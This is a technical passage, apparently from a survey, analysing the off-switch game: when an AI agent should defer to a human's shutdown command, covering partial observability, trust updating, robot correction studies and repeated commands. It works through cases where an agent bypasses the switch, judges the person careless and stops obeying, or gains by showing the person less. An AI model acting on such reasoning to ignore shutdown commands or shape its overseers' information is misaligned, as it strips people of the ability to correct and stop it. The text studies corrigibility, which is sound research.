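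The rule gives only the sign of Δ, though, and its size is sometimes trivial. An agent with μ = 10 and σ = 1 should bypass a human with β = 1, since 10 is far more than 0.5, but its expected gain from doing so is only about 0.0007 because people with that noise level almost never stop an action worth 10. Even a small downside to tampering with the switch would outweigh that gain, and the game leaves such downsides out. With β = 10, the human would press the switch about a quarter of the time, and the agent would gain about 2.7 by bypassing them. This human is more like the toddler, although whether a real toddler presses a red button probably has little to do with how the car is driving.

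Under the rule, a larger σ always favors deference, so a designer might try to secure deference by making the agent less certain than its evidence warrants. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues examined this in a version of the game where the agent first receives a noisy observation of the human's preferences. The agent produced the most value when its uncertainty matched the correct Bayesian answer. Uncertainty beyond that strengthened its incentive to defer but made it less useful, especially when it had more actions to choose from.

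### Dropping the bell curve and the soft-max

These formulas depend on two convenient assumptions: that the agent's beliefs are normally distributed and that the human's errors follow the noisily rational (soft-max) formula. Wängberg and colleagues argue that in many cases neither assumption is natural, and they replace both. In their model, the human picks the better option with some probability, which may differ between good and bad actions.

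Wängberg and colleagues represent a person who makes mistakes as someone who is always rational but doesn't always want the right thing. With some probability this person wants what is best for them, and otherwise they want the exact opposite and choose accordingly. The off-switch game then splits into four smaller games, according to whether the action is good or bad and whether the person wants what is best. The players agree if the person does, but otherwise the game is zero-sum, so whatever one player gains the other loses. This conflict can arise even though the agent cares only about the human's good, because an agent that thinks someone is mistaken about their own interests has a reason to keep the decision from them. Wängberg and colleagues mention stock trades that take milliseconds, too little time for a person to process the data.

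Let *p*₊ and *p*₋ be the probabilities that the action is good and bad, *e*₊ and *e*₋ its average value in each case, and *r*₊ and *r*₋ the probabilities that the human then chooses correctly. Acting at once beats waiting when

*p*₊ × (1 − *r*₊) × *e*₊ > *p*₋ × *r*₋ × |*e*₋|.

(Some signs and subscripts in the printed version are wrong, but this condition follows from the paper's definitions.) The condition generalizes the comparison from the running example. The left side is the benefit lost to false presses, and the right side is the harm that correct presses prevent.

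The generalisation lets the agent model people who don't fit the soft-max. A noisily rational human is as likely to stop an action worth +1 as to allow one worth −1. Agrawal and colleagues use this symmetry to show that an agent with an average estimate of μ has the same incentive to wait as one whose beliefs are the mirror image. The nervous passenger breaks the symmetry by stopping 25 per cent of actions worth +1 but allowing only 5 per cent of actions worth −1. No single value of β fits both figures, but setting *r*₊ = 0.75 and *r*₋ = 0.95 does.

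Wängberg and colleagues overstate their result when they present it as covering any pattern of irrationality, because multiplying *r*₊ by *e*₊ assumes that the human is equally reliable about slightly good and very good actions. Suppose half of the good actions are worth 0.1 and half are worth 1.9, for the same average of 1, and the person wrongly stops half of the minor ones and none of the major ones, which is still 25 per cent of good actions. The condition gives a loss of 0.25 per good action, but the true loss is 0.025, because the person wrongly stops only minor actions. With *L* = 1 and the person stopping 95 per cent of bad actions, the condition gives an incentive to defer of −0.13, while the correct value is about +0.07, so the agent would bypass someone it should have deferred to. To avoid this, it has to know which good actions people tend to stop as well as how many.

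### A person who knows less than the agent

In all these models the human knows what the action is worth, even if they choose badly. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2025) instead assumes a human who reasons perfectly but may not see everything the agent sees. Both players want the same outcome, each observes part of the situation, and the agent still has its three moves.

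In their main example, a person asks an AI assistant to delete some files from a computer that is equally likely to run version 1.0 or version 2.0 of its operating system. Only the person knows which version it runs. The assistant writes some code, which is equally likely to be legacy code that suits version 1.0 or modern code that suits version 2.0, and only the assistant knows which kind it wrote. The table shows the value of running the code. Not running it is worth 0.

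| Version (human sees) | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

Modern code crashes the older system, while legacy code on the newer one simply fails without doing much harm.

Suppose the assistant always asks before it runs anything. A person with version 1.0 stands to gain 3 or lose 5 with equal probability, an average of −1, so they press the off switch. With version 2.0 the average is +2, so they let the code run. Over the four equally likely cases, the average payoff from always asking is (0 + 0 − 1 + 5)/4, or 1.

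Suppose an assistant has written legacy code and knows that this person will press if they have version 1.0, where the code would have worked, and allow it if they have version 2.0, where it will fail. A press would then happen exactly when running the code is good, so the likelihood ratio is zero and a press would make the assistant certain that it should have gone ahead. If the assistant has written modern code, the same person will press exactly when the code would crash the computer, and a press would be perfect evidence that running it is bad. The person follows the same rule in both cases, but what their press means depends on which kind of code the assistant wrote, which only the assistant can see.

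The assistant should therefore run legacy code without asking, which is worth +1 on average, rather than wait, which is worth −0.5. With modern code it should wait, which is worth 2.5, rather than run the code at once, which is worth 0. Together these choices are worth 7/4 on average, and Garber and colleagues show that no other pair of policies does better. So an agent can have a reason to avoid shutdown even when the human is rational and both want the same thing. Theorem 1 rules this out in the original off-switch game.

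Because the assistant asks only about modern code, a person who knows its policy can tell from the question that the code is modern. Garber and colleagues describe waiting as a form of implicit communication for this reason. An assistant that always asked would convey nothing by asking. *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (2026) finds the same effect in a game where asking and overseeing both carry a penalty. If the AI asks in only one of two situations, the human learns from the question which one it is and can switch off the action when it would do harm. If the AI asks in both, the human has to give the same answer in both.

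Garber and colleagues prove that always waiting is optimal if the agent has no useful private information, meaning that its observations add nothing useful to the human's. The original off-switch game meets this condition because the human knows *U*. They also prove that the agent never needs to ask if the human's observations add nothing to its own.

In the file example, if the assistant told the person which code it had written, the person could allow exactly the code that works. The assistant could then always wait, and the average would rise to 2. The toddler, by contrast, would decide no better after an explanation. The person could also tell the assistant which version they have. The assistant could then decide every case by itself, and the average would again be 2. Full communication in either direction gives the best outcome, but only communication from the agent to the human guarantees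 that the agent can achieve it by always deferring.

### Why partial information can reduce deference

Between these extremes, the agent does not always defer more as the human learns more. Garber and colleagues show this with a variant of the file game that has three equally likely versions and two types of code. One type is worth +1 on version 1.0, −2 on 1.1 and +3 on 2.0. The other is worth −5, +3 and +3 on the same versions. A person who sees only the first digit of the version number allows code on 2.0 and stops it on the others, and the assistant does best to wait every time, for an average of 1.

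A person who can see the full number can get better results from the second type of code by allowing it on 1.1 and 2.0 and stopping it on 1.0. But this rule is wrong for the first type, which works on 1.0 and fails on 1.1. The person still can't tell the types apart, so the best arrangement is for them to follow this rule anyway and for the assistant to run the first type without asking. The average rises to 4/3, and the assistant waits half as often.

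Letting the agent send a message can have the same result if the message is too short. The next table adapts an example from the longer version of *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024). One payoff is slightly higher relative to the others than in the original, where always waiting ties for best. The agent's code is type X, Y or Z, the person has one of four machines, and all twelve combinations are equally likely.

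| Machine (human sees) | X | Y | Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +10 | −20 | −2 |
| 2 | −20 | +10 | −2 |
| 3 | −20 | −20 | +3 |
| 4 | +20 | +20 | +20 |

If the agent can't send a message, it should always wait. The person allows the code only on machine 4, where everything works, and the average payoff is 60/12, or 5. Running Z without asking would give slightly less, 59/12.

Now the agent can send one of two messages before the person decides. It does best by using them to tell X from Y, because confusing those two loses 20. That leaves no separate message for Z. If Z shares a message with Y, the person has to apply the same rule to both. They will allow Z on machine 2, where it loses 2, and stop it on machine 3, where it would have gained 3. Z's payoffs over the four machines then total 18, compared with 19 if the agent runs Z without asking. So the agent now waits for X and Y and bypasses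 the person for Z, and the average rises to 79/12, or about 6.6. With a third message, the agent could name all three types. It would then always wait again, and the average would be about 6.9.

Without messages, running Z unasked was not worthwhile. The person was going to stop everything except on machine 4 anyway, so grouping Z with the others did no harm. Once the agent can tell the person whether it has X or Y, the person can make finer decisions about those two, and grouping Z with them interferes with those decisions. The paper's example also allows Z to be much more common than X and Y, with its payoffs scaled down to match. Adding one message can then take the agent from always waiting to almost never waiting. In a similar example, restricting what the human can say to the agent can also make the agent wait less.

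These arrangements seem to require a person who knows the agent's policy and adjusts to it. Finding the best pair of policies is also NP-hard, so no known method does it quickly in every case. Garber and colleagues therefore consider a simpler human who decides only from what they see and infers nothing from being asked. In the file games, this person follows the same rule as before, so the agent still has reason to bypass them.

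Giving this simpler human more information can even make the outcome worse. Suppose an action is worth +1 in the first of three situations, −4 in the third, and either +2 or −3 in the second, depending on something only the agent sees. A person who can tell the situations apart presses the off switch in the second, because the action's average value there is −0.5. This avoids the −3 but also gives up the +2, and the average payoff is 1/3. A person who can't tell the first two situations apart allows the action in both. The agent then asks only if it has seen that the second situation would be worth +2, and otherwise switches itself off, which raises the average payoff to 1/2. An agent that could choose what this person sees would therefore have a reason to show them less.

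All of these examples have one round, no penalty for asking questions, and payoffs chosen to prove a point, and Garber and colleagues leave open how often anything like them occurs in practice. They also answer the objection that bypassing the human can't be bad if it maximises the human's own payoff, by noting that the payoff in the model may leave out part of what people care about. For instance, someone may want the final say over what runs on their computer, even if that means a few failed deletions. An agent that always asks loses 0.75 of a possible 1.75 in the first file game, but less than 0.1 of a possible 6.6 in the game with two messages.

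## Judging the action and the person from the same command

So far the agent has known how often the person presses the off switch for good actions and for bad ones. A robot newly installed in someone's home has to learn this from what the person does, so a press is evidence about the person as well as about the action.

### Explaining away

Henrion and Druzdzel (2013), in *Qualitative propagation and scenario-based approaches to explanation of probabilistic reasoning*, asked people to think aloud about this story. Harry is visiting a new acquaintance and starts to sneeze. He may be getting a cold, or a cat in the house may have set off an allergy. Then he notices small paw prints on the furniture. Most people concluded that Harry should now think a cold less likely, because a cat would explain the sneezing. When he hears a small dog barking next door, a cold becomes more likely again, because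 the dog would explain the paw prints.

In this pattern, called *explaining away*, one explanation becomes less probable when another accounts for the same observation. Before Harry sneezed, finding out about a cat would not have changed how likely he thought it was that he was getting a cold. Similarly, when someone has just told an agent to stop, the action may be bad or the person may be careless, and evidence for one makes the other less likely.

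Suppose the agent thinks the person is reliable with probability 0.8 and careless with probability 0.2. A reliable person presses for 95 per cent of bad actions and 5 per cent of good ones. A careless person presses half the time, whatever the action. As before, the agent starts with a probability of 0.10 that its action is bad. Bayes' rule gives the last column of the table.

| Person and action | Before the press | Chance of a press | After the press |
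|---|---|---|---|
| Reliable, bad | 0.08 | 0.95 | 0.36 |
| Reliable, good | 0.72 | 0.05 | 0.17 |
| Careless, bad | 0.02 | 0.50 | 0.05 |
| Careless, good | 0.18 | 0.50 | 0.42 |

The shutdown command raises the probability that the action is bad from 0.10 to 0.41, and the probability that the person is careless from 0.20 to 0.47. An agent that was sure the person was reliable would have raised the probability of a bad action to 0.68.

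This difference can decide whether the agent obeys. When *L* = 1, the threshold for stopping is 0.50, and an agent that trusts the person stops while an agent that is unsure about the person continues. In the off-switch game, the agent has to decide beforehand whether to wait. The unsure agent bypasses the switch unless *L* is above about 1.5. If it knew the person was reliable, it would wait whenever *L* was above about 0.5.

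For this one decision, the agent acts just as it would with someone known to press for 86 per cent of bad actions and 14 per cent of good ones, which are the averages over the two kinds of person. But the press also leads the agent to judge the person less reliable, which affects how it interprets the next command. The likelihood ratio of a press falls from about 6.1 before this command to about 2.8 for a later press against a new action. That later press would raise the probability that the new action is bad from 0.10 to only 0.24.

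The agent's two conclusions also depend on each other. If it learns that the person is careless, the probability that the action is bad falls from 0.41 back to 0.10. If it inspects its work and finds that the action was good, the probability that the person is careless rises from 0.47 to 0.71. An agent that stored only the two separate probabilities, 0.41 and 0.47, and treated them as independent would miss both inferences.

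Inattention does not always explain a press away. A companion paper, *Intercausal Reasoning with Uninstantiated Ancestor Nodes* (Druzdzel and Henrion, 2013), gives an exact condition for when one cause explains away another. For the off switch, this means that learning which kind of person pressed makes a bad action less likely if that kind has the lower likelihood ratio. The careless person's ratio is 1 and the reliable person's is 19, but the complacent supervisor described earlier has a ratio of 30. An agent that learned this supervisor had pressed would put the probability of a bad action at 0.77, higher than if the reliable person had pressed.

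### A press cannot make the action look better

However little the agent thinks of the person, there is a limit to how far it can explain a press away. Suppose the person belongs to one of several types. Let *w* be the prior probability of a type, *a* the probability that this type presses if the action is bad, and *b* the probability that it presses if the action is good. If the person's type and the action's quality are independent before the press, each type has the same weight *w* for good actions as for bad ones. Then

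P(press | bad) − P(press | good) = Σ *w* × (*a* − *b*),

where Σ means the sum over all types. If no type presses more often for good actions than for bad ones, no term in the sum is negative, so the likelihood ratio is at least 1. A press therefore never lowers the probability that the action is bad. It raises it if the person has any chance of being a type that presses more for bad actions.

In the example, the sum is 0.8 × 0.90 + 0.2 × 0, or 0.72. If the agent had been 99 per cent sure that the person was careless, a shutdown command would still have raised the probability that the action was bad from 10 to 10.2 per cent. Such an agent will ignore most shutdown commands, but it has no reason to treat one as encouragement to continue.

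Druzdzel and Henrion likewise define a positive influence as one that holds for every value of the other causes. They note that leaving another cause unobserved does not change the direction of such an influence. It can, however, reverse explaining away. In one of their numerical examples, evidence for one cause makes a second less likely whenever the value of a third is known, but more likely when the third is unknown.

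Both conditions in the proof matter. Suppose a robot's panel shows a green lamp when all is well, and there is a 30 per cent chance that the person thinks green signals a fault. Someone who makes this mistake presses the shutdown button for 95 per cent of good actions and 5 per cent of bad ones. Someone who reads the lamp correctly is lenient, and presses for 30 per cent of bad actions and 10 per cent of good ones. A press then lowers the probability that the action is bad from 10 to 6.6 per cent, because people who misread the lamp, though less common, press so much more often that they account for most presses.

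The quality of an action and the reliability of the person supervising it may not be independent, because they can both depend on where and when the robot is working. For example, a factory robot might do its dangerous work under an experienced operator and give harmless demonstrations during public tours. In this example, the operator stops 30 per cent of bad actions and 1 per cent of good ones, while visitors press the switch half the time whatever the robot does. If 90 per cent of the robot's bad actions happen under the operator and 80 per cent of its good ones happen on tours, a press lowers the probability of a bad action from 10 to about 8 per cent, because it makes it more likely that visitors are present. This happens even though no one is more likely to stop a good action than a bad one. If the robot can see who pressed, the problem disappears. When the operator is present, a press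 raises the probability of a bad action from 33 to 94 per cent, while a visitor's press leaves the probability unchanged.

The action may also affect the person's reliability. If a care robot gives someone the wrong pill and it makes them drowsy, they may be less likely to press the shutdown button than if the pill had been right. A press would then suggest that they are awake and that the robot gave them the right pill.

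### Why a confident agent doubts the person

Philosophers and psychologists have studied the same inference in testimony. *Knowledge through social networks* (Hahn, Merdes and von Sydow, 2024) gives the example of someone who tells you that the Earth is flat. You should then think a flat Earth very slightly more likely and the speaker less reliable. Likewise, a shutdown command makes an agent that believes its action is good less confident both in the action and in the reliability of the person who gave the command.

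One model of this comes from the philosophers Bovens and Hartmann. Their source is either perfectly reliable or answers at random. Merdes, von Sydow and Hahn (2020), in *Formal models of source reliability*, compare it with a rival and set out how each revises trust. Applied to the off switch, with *h* for the prior probability that the action is bad, ρ for the prior probability that the person is reliable and *c* for the chance that an unreliable person presses, Bovens and Hartmann's rule is

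P(reliable | press) = *h*ρ / [*h*ρ + (1 − ρ)*c*].

This is greater than ρ only if *h* is greater than *c*, so a press increases trust only if the agent already thought a bad action was more likely than a random press. With *h* = 0.1, ρ = 0.8 and *c* = 0.5, trust falls from 0.80 to 0.44.

The same is true of the earlier example, in which even a reliable person sometimes errs. The next table shows how one press affects agents that start with different beliefs about the action but the same 0.20 probability that the person is careless.

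| Probability of bad before | Probability of bad after | Probability of careless after |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.11 | 0.65 |
| 0.10 | 0.41 | 0.47 |
| 0.50 | 0.86 | 0.20 |

When a person tells it to shut down, an agent that is 98 per cent sure of its action mostly learns that the person is probably careless. An agent with no opinion about the action accepts the person's judgement and learns nothing about them. If nobody gives the command, the confident agent's probability that the person is careless falls from 0.20 to 0.13. A confident agent therefore comes to trust people who agree with it, whether or not it is right.

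The rival model, by the philosopher Erik Olsson, lets a source have any degree of reliability, from always right to always wrong. The proof above does not apply to this model because it includes people who press more for good actions than for bad ones. A press counts against the action if the person's average reliability under the agent's beliefs is above one half, and in the action's favour if it is below.

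Suppose the agent starts with the beliefs used in Merdes and colleagues' simulations, which give an average reliability of 0.67. One press against an action it thinks 90 per cent likely to be good lowers this to 0.55, and a second press against another such action lowers it to 0.45. The agent would then treat a further press as a sign that it was doing well. Von Sydow, Merdes and Hahn (2019), in *The Temporal Dynamics of Belief-based Updating of Epistemic Trust*, found a similar effect in simulated groups, in which some agents came to treat opposing reports as support for their own view. These agents were only applying the updating rule and had no motive to protect their beliefs.

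### Judging people by outcomes or by expectations

An agent that can find out who was right has a better way to judge reliability. Hahn and colleagues give the example of a pregnancy test, whose makers can compare its results with later births. They contrast this outcome-based method with the expectation-based one, in which listeners judge a source by how well its claims fit what they already believe.

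An off switch makes the outcome-based method difficult. The agent can usually see how an action turned out if the person allows it, but after a shutdown it never sees what would have happened, so it can't directly check whether the shutdown was a mistake. Unless it can inspect the situation or ask, it has to rely on its own opinion of the action, which the person was questioning.

Merdes and colleagues used simulations to test how much an agent gains by revising its trust in this way. Each agent received ten reports from one source about a single claim. The simulations compared the two models with an agent that always assumed the source was right 66 per cent of the time. With no prior knowledge of the claim, all three ended up with about equally accurate beliefs. None discovered that a source was systematically wrong, because all of them began by trusting it somewhat. Knowing how often such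 claims were true helped Olsson's agent when the source was misleading. But when nearly all such claims were true, or nearly all false, both trust-revising agents relied so heavily on this knowledge that they virtually ignored the reports. A robot whose actions have nearly always been good could similarly give too little weight to a command to stop.

Keeping trust fixed at a slightly wrong value may do less damage than revising it. Hahn, Merdes and von Sydow's *How good is your evidence and how would you know?* (2018) identified conditions in which agents that misjudge the quality of their evidence still reach accurate beliefs. The main ones are that the agent is right about which way the evidence points and that the pieces of evidence are independent. In Olsson's model, revising trust can violate the first condition. In the 2024 simulations, agents that revised their trust sometimes split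 into groups certain of opposite answers even without communicating, whereas agents with fixed trust split only when they communicated.

People also judge a source by whether its claims are expected. In *The Bi-directional Relationship between Source Characteristics and Message Content* (Collins, Hahn and colleagues, 2018), participants rated a source's reliability from 0 to 10 before and after reading a claim. One of the unexpected claims was a nurse's recommendation of valium for a severe cough. Among 131 participants, unexpected claims lowered the ratings by about 1.1 points on average and expected ones raised them by about 0.5. A replication with 79 people confirmed the rise but left the fall uncertain. In another experiment, which didn't ask about reliability, the source made a second, unrelated claim. People found it about 0.6 points more convincing if the first claim had been expected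 than if it had been unexpected.

A single measure of reliability can also lead an agent to the wrong prediction. In *The Bias‐and‐Expertise Model*, Young and de‐Wit (2025) describe a politician who defends a series of their party's failed policies. A listener who tracks only reliability would expect the politician to be wrong again and call the party's next success a failure, while one who recognises bias would expect praise. Their model therefore separates bias from lack of expertise, and it predicted how participants in two studies changed their beliefs.

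This distinction also matters for shutdown. If a car mistakes the nervous passenger described earlier for a careless one, it will discount the passenger's silence as well as their presses, even though a nervous passenger's silence is strong evidence that the drive is going well.

### A robot arm that infers objectives and noise together

Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, applied joint inference to a real robot arm. People guided or pushed the arm as it carried a cup, and the robot used this input to infer both what they wanted and how noisy the input was. The people were correcting the robot rather than shutting it down, but as with a shutdown command, it had to either revise its estimate of what they wanted or attribute their input to error.

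The arm described each possible objective θ as a set of weights on a few features of its motion, such as the cup's distance from the table. For each pair of an objective and a noise level β, it updated its belief *b* by

*b*(θ, β | input) ∝ P(input | θ, β) × *b*(θ, β),

where ∝ means that the results still have to be rescaled to sum to one. (Bobu and colleagues use β for the inverse of the noise level, which they call the robot's situational confidence.) If an objective makes the input sensible, the arm favours that objective with a low β. If none does, a high β fits best. At a very high β, every input is about equally likely under every objective, so the arm's beliefs about the objective hardly change.

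This calculation was too slow to run while someone was pushing the arm, so Bobu and colleagues approximated it in steps. The arm first compared the push, *u*, with the gentlest push, *u*\*, that would have changed its known features by the same amount. In the notation used here, the estimated noise level is

β = 2λ(‖*u*‖² − ‖*u*\*‖²)/*k*,

where ‖*u*‖ is the size of the push, *k* is the number of directions in which the person can push and λ is the weight the model gives to human effort. Someone who wants the cup lower pushes it straight down, which gives a low β. Someone who turns the cup upright may also lower it a little, but as a way of lowering the cup this is inefficient, so β comes out high.

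From this estimate and the change in features, the arm worked out the probability *q* that the person was correcting something it had a feature for. It then changed its weights by

new θ = old θ − α × *q* × (features after the push − features planned),

where α sets the size of the step. The minus sign appears because the weights measure how undesirable each feature is, so a push that brings the cup closer to the table makes distance from the table count as worse. If *q* is 1, the arm learns from the push in full, as earlier methods did. If *q* is 0, it learns nothing. To estimate *q*, the arm used data from earlier pushes for which the researchers knew what people had been trying to correct.

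Bobu and colleagues first tested the slower method on demonstrations. Twelve people guided the arm from a shelf to a table, past a laptop. The arm had features for efficiency, distance from the table and distance from the laptop. When people tried to avoid the laptop, the method inferred the correct objective with high confidence from ten of the twelve demonstrations. When they tried to keep the cup away from their own body, which the arm had no feature for, the method usually gave every objective a low probability and inferred a high noise level.

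Two further tests showed how this can go wrong. With a different starting position, some people who were trying to keep the arm away from their own body also happened to keep it away from the laptop, and the arm concluded with high confidence that they cared about the laptop. In the other test, people tried to keep the cup close to the table. The arm had a feature for this, but its model predicted that they would lower the cup at once, and most people lowered it gradually. Their demonstrations therefore looked noisy, and the arm could identify the objective clearly only by combining all twelve.

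In a study of learning from pushes, another twelve people each tried both the new method and one that assumed a fixed noise level. The arm carried the cup too high in two tasks and held it at the wrong angle in the other two. For each problem, the arm had the relevant feature in only one of the two tasks.

When the arm lacked the feature, the new method brought its behaviour significantly closer to the desired motion (*p* = 0.001), and its weights shifted less during learning (*p* = 0.0025). When the arm had the feature, the methods did not differ significantly on either measure. Participants also reported less unintended learning with the new method (*p* = 0.0046), but their ratings of how well the arm completed the task and understood what they wanted were not significantly higher. When someone tried to correct a tilted cup and the arm had no feature for tilt, the new method kept it from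 learning something false about the table, but could not teach it to hold the cup upright.

### An error or a missing concept

A high noise level can mean that the person made a mistake, or that they were right about something the robot has no concept for. Bobu and colleagues suggest two responses when no objective explains the input. A robot working with the person might stop and ask for clarification, while one doing a task near someone might dismiss the correction and continue.

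Dismissing the correction makes sense if the person slipped, but if the robot lacks a concept, it should stop, because the person may be reacting to harm that the robot cannot represent. The robot cannot determine which is true from its estimate of β. Bobu and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot distinguish a missing objective from a wrong model of how people give input, and the demonstrations near the table show that the second problem occurs in practice.

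In the running example, suppose the agent has checked for every kind of harm it knows about, found none, and so assigns zero probability to its action being bad. It is then certain that any press is a mistake, and a press raises its probability that the person is careless from 20 to 71 per cent. Suppose instead that it keeps a 5 per cent probability for kinds of harm it has no concept for, and expects people to notice these as reliably as any others. The same press then raises the probability of such harm to 24 per cent. If a bad action would lose five times what a good one gains, this agent should stop, while the first would carry on.

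More evidence may help the robot decide which explanation is right. Random slips should be scattered across its actions, while a person with a concern unfamiliar to the robot is likely to object to similar things each time, such as the cup tilting. To notice this pattern, the robot has to record the commands it could not explain and what it was doing when it received them. Bobu and colleagues expect that varied input will make it harder for one wrong objective to explain everything, but warn that the more objectives a robot can represent, the more likely one is to fit by accident. Such a robot could misunderstand a command and still infer a low noise level, as the arm did when it wrongly inferred that people were worried about the laptop.

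## Repeated commands: when deference grows and when it shrinks

Suppose a household robot offers to vacuum the stairs, then to drill holes for a shelf, then to grind some coffee, and each time the same person tells it to stop. The person may be careless, or the robot may have missed a problem with each job. The explanation the robot favours depends on how it thinks the three jobs are connected.

As before, each job has a 0.10 probability of being bad, and the person has a 0.8 probability of being reliable and is otherwise careless. A reliable person presses for 95 per cent of bad jobs and 5 per cent of good ones, while a careless person presses half the time. A bad job now loses *L* = 2, so the robot should stop whenever the probability that the job is bad exceeds 1/3. The person can tell the robot to stop but can't force it to.

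### When the robot judges each job separately

Suppose the robot treats the quality of each job as independent of the others, but remembers how the person has behaved. A reliable person stops 14 per cent of the robot's jobs and a careless one stops 50 per cent, so each stop multiplies the odds that the person is careless by about 3.6.

| Press | Current job is bad | Person is careless | Value of carrying on |
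|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.41 | 0.47 | −0.22 |
| Second | 0.24 | 0.76 | +0.29 |
| Third | 0.15 | 0.92 | +0.56 |

The robot obeys once and then stops obeying. If the presses continue, it becomes almost certain that the person is careless, and the probability that the current job is bad returns to 0.10, the same as with no press at all. Because it has the same evidence about all three jobs, the robot also revises its view of the first one. After the third press, it gives only a 0.15 probability that vacuuming the stairs was a bad idea, and concludes that it probably shouldn't have stopped. These figures leave out anything the robot might learn by watching what happens when it carries on.

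If the switch always works, the robot has to decide before each job whether to wait for the person, and a press makes it less willing to wait the next time. Its incentive to defer is +0.05 before the first job. If the person presses the switch, the incentive falls to −0.09, so the robot bypasses the switch for the second job. If the person allows the first job, the incentive rises to +0.08.

If the person then stayed silent twice in a row, the robot would wait again. But a robot that bypasses the switch can't observe whether the person would have stayed silent. In *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry*, for example, the AI has to ask in a given round to see whether the human trusts it or wants to oversee it. A robot that stops asking after one press could keep its low estimate of the person's reliability indefinitely.

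### When one fault could make every job bad

All three jobs are noisy. Suppose there is a 0.10 probability that the robot's estimate of reward gives far too little weight to noise. All three jobs are bad if it does and good if it doesn't. The first press has the same effect as before, but later presses are now evidence against the robot's estimate.

The table shows this case on the left. The right side shows a robot that gives the shared fault a probability of only 0.02 and otherwise judges the jobs separately, so that each job still starts with a 0.10 probability of being bad.

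| Press | Bad (shared fault) | Careless (shared fault) | Bad (2% shared) | Careless (2% shared) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.41 | 0.47 | 0.41 | 0.47 |
| Second | 0.62 | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.65 |
| Third | 0.76 | 0.27 | 0.43 | 0.62 |

The difference depends on how likely a run of presses is under each explanation. If the jobs are unrelated, a reliable person would stop all three only 0.3 per cent of the time and a careless one 12.5 per cent of the time, so three presses in a row make the robot doubt the person. *Belief Updating without Complete Trust* (2026) describes the same reaction to text messages. We may worry about a relative who texts to ask for money but suspect a scam if an acquaintance does, because a genuine request from an acquaintance is much less likely.

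If the jobs could share a fault, a reliable person would stop all three about 9 per cent of the time, because they would nearly always do so when the fault is real. A careless person would stop all three 12.5 per cent of the time, which is not much more often, so the three presses together only slightly reduce the robot's trust in the person. The first press makes the robot suspect carelessness, but the next two remove most of that suspicion and make the robot doubt its own estimate instead. After one press, its incentive to defer on the next noisy job rises from +0.05 to +0.29, whereas the incentive for the robot that judges jobs separately falls to −0.09.

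Even a small probability of a shared fault makes a large difference. If it is 2 per cent, the robot obeys every press, and the fourth raises the probability that the job is bad to 0.56. If it is 1 per cent, the probabilities that the job is bad after each of the four presses are 0.41, 0.30, 0.31 and 0.41, so the robot ignores the second and third presses but obeys the fourth. If it is zero, the robot obeys only the first press, because repeated presses cannot raise the probability of a shared fault above zero.

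Most agents should probably allow for an error in their learned estimate of reward. A rug may be wet today for reasons unrelated to coffee, but if an agent uses one estimate to choose everything it does, an error in that estimate can affect many of its choices at once.

### When one false belief causes several presses

A person's errors can also have a shared cause. Suppose the person thinks a baby is asleep upstairs, but the robot saw the baby leave with her grandmother. The person will stop every noisy job, just as a reliable person would if the robot underrated noise.

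Suppose this false belief has a probability of 0.05, taken from the reliable person's share, and someone who holds it stops 95 per cent of noisy jobs whether or not noise matters. The three presses raise the probability that the jobs are bad to 0.34, 0.47 and 0.54. Further presses can never raise it above 0.64. They rule out carelessness, but they are exactly as likely under a false belief as under a real fault, so the robot can't use them to tell which is the cause.

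If the false belief starts at 0.20 instead, the probabilities are 0.23, 0.27 and 0.29, and they never exceed 0.31. This limit is below the threshold of 1/3, so the robot will ignore the person however often they tell it to stop, even though every command makes it slightly more confident that the person is right.

To get past this ceiling, the robot needs evidence that is more likely under one explanation than the other. It could tell the person that the baby is out. If the person then repeats the command, the probability that the jobs are bad rises to 0.58, assuming the news corrects the false belief. A command from a second person could also help, raising the probability to 0.45 if that person's beliefs are independent of the first person's. This would not work if both people were relying on the same faulty baby monitor.

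Philosophers of science have studied a similar question about instruments. *Varieties of Error and Varieties of Evidence in Scientific Inference* (2023) describes the variety-of-evidence thesis as the claim that, other things being equal, independent lines of investigation confirm a hypothesis more than repetitions of similar studies do. But Hartmann and Bovens (2001) showed that one unreliable instrument can sometimes confirm a hypothesis more than several independent ones do.

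To illustrate this exception with the off switch, suppose each person has a 0.2 probability of being perfectly reliable, and otherwise presses at random 10 per cent of the time. Two presses from one person multiply the odds of a shared fault by 26, while one press from each of two people multiplies them by only about 12. An unreliable person would seldom press twice, so the second press is good evidence that the person is reliable.

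*The Independence Condition in the Variety-of-Evidence Thesis* (Claveau, 2013) found that the thesis holds again if unreliable sources are systematically biased. If one in ten unreliable people always presses and the rest never do, two presses from the same person multiply the odds by 3.5, the same as a single press, while one press from each of two people multiplies them by about 12. So whether a robot should ask someone else depends on whether it suspects random mistakes or a fixed misunderstanding.

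### Why outcomes may not settle the question

A robot that obeys a shutdown command never sees what its action would have done, so it can't use the outcome to check the command. Learning theorists call this kind of problem apple tasting. *Self-Directed Apple Tasting* (Devale, Phillips and Ramaswami, 2026) studies a learner who chooses which apple to consider next and finds out whether it was good only by eating it. The paper shows that, when some rule in a known set sorts the apples correctly, the number of mistakes can behave in four ways as the number of apples grows. Depending on the set, it can stay bounded, grow at most logarithmically, grow roughly with the square root of the number of apples, or grow in proportion to that number.

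A robot that always obeys never sees the results of the actions people have warned it against. To check the warnings, it would have to disobey some of them, and a bad action can do serious damage. The contextual-bandit game has the same limitation. A shutdown lasts for one round and produces no observation, so both players learn about the quality of the AI's actions mainly from the rounds in which it acts.

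A robot that disobeys sees the result but still has to decide whether it was good. Von Sydow and colleagues raise this difficulty about judging any source by outcomes, noting that even with a pregnancy test we don't observe the pregnancy directly, only a belly or, later, a baby. A robot that vacuums despite a command sees clean stairs. If it gives too little weight to noise, it will count this as a success and the command as a false press. Three such results raise its probability that the person is careless from 0.20 to above 0.99, even if the person is reliable and was right all three times.

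The mistake here is to treat the robot's own grade as the truth. Clean stairs would look like a success whether or not noise mattered, so a robot that allowed for a fault in its estimate should not let the grade change its opinion of the person. It would need different evidence, such as whether anyone complained. In the contextual-bandit game, the AI sees what happened but not how much the human valued it. It learns what the human wants mainly from being overruled, which can happen only when it asks.

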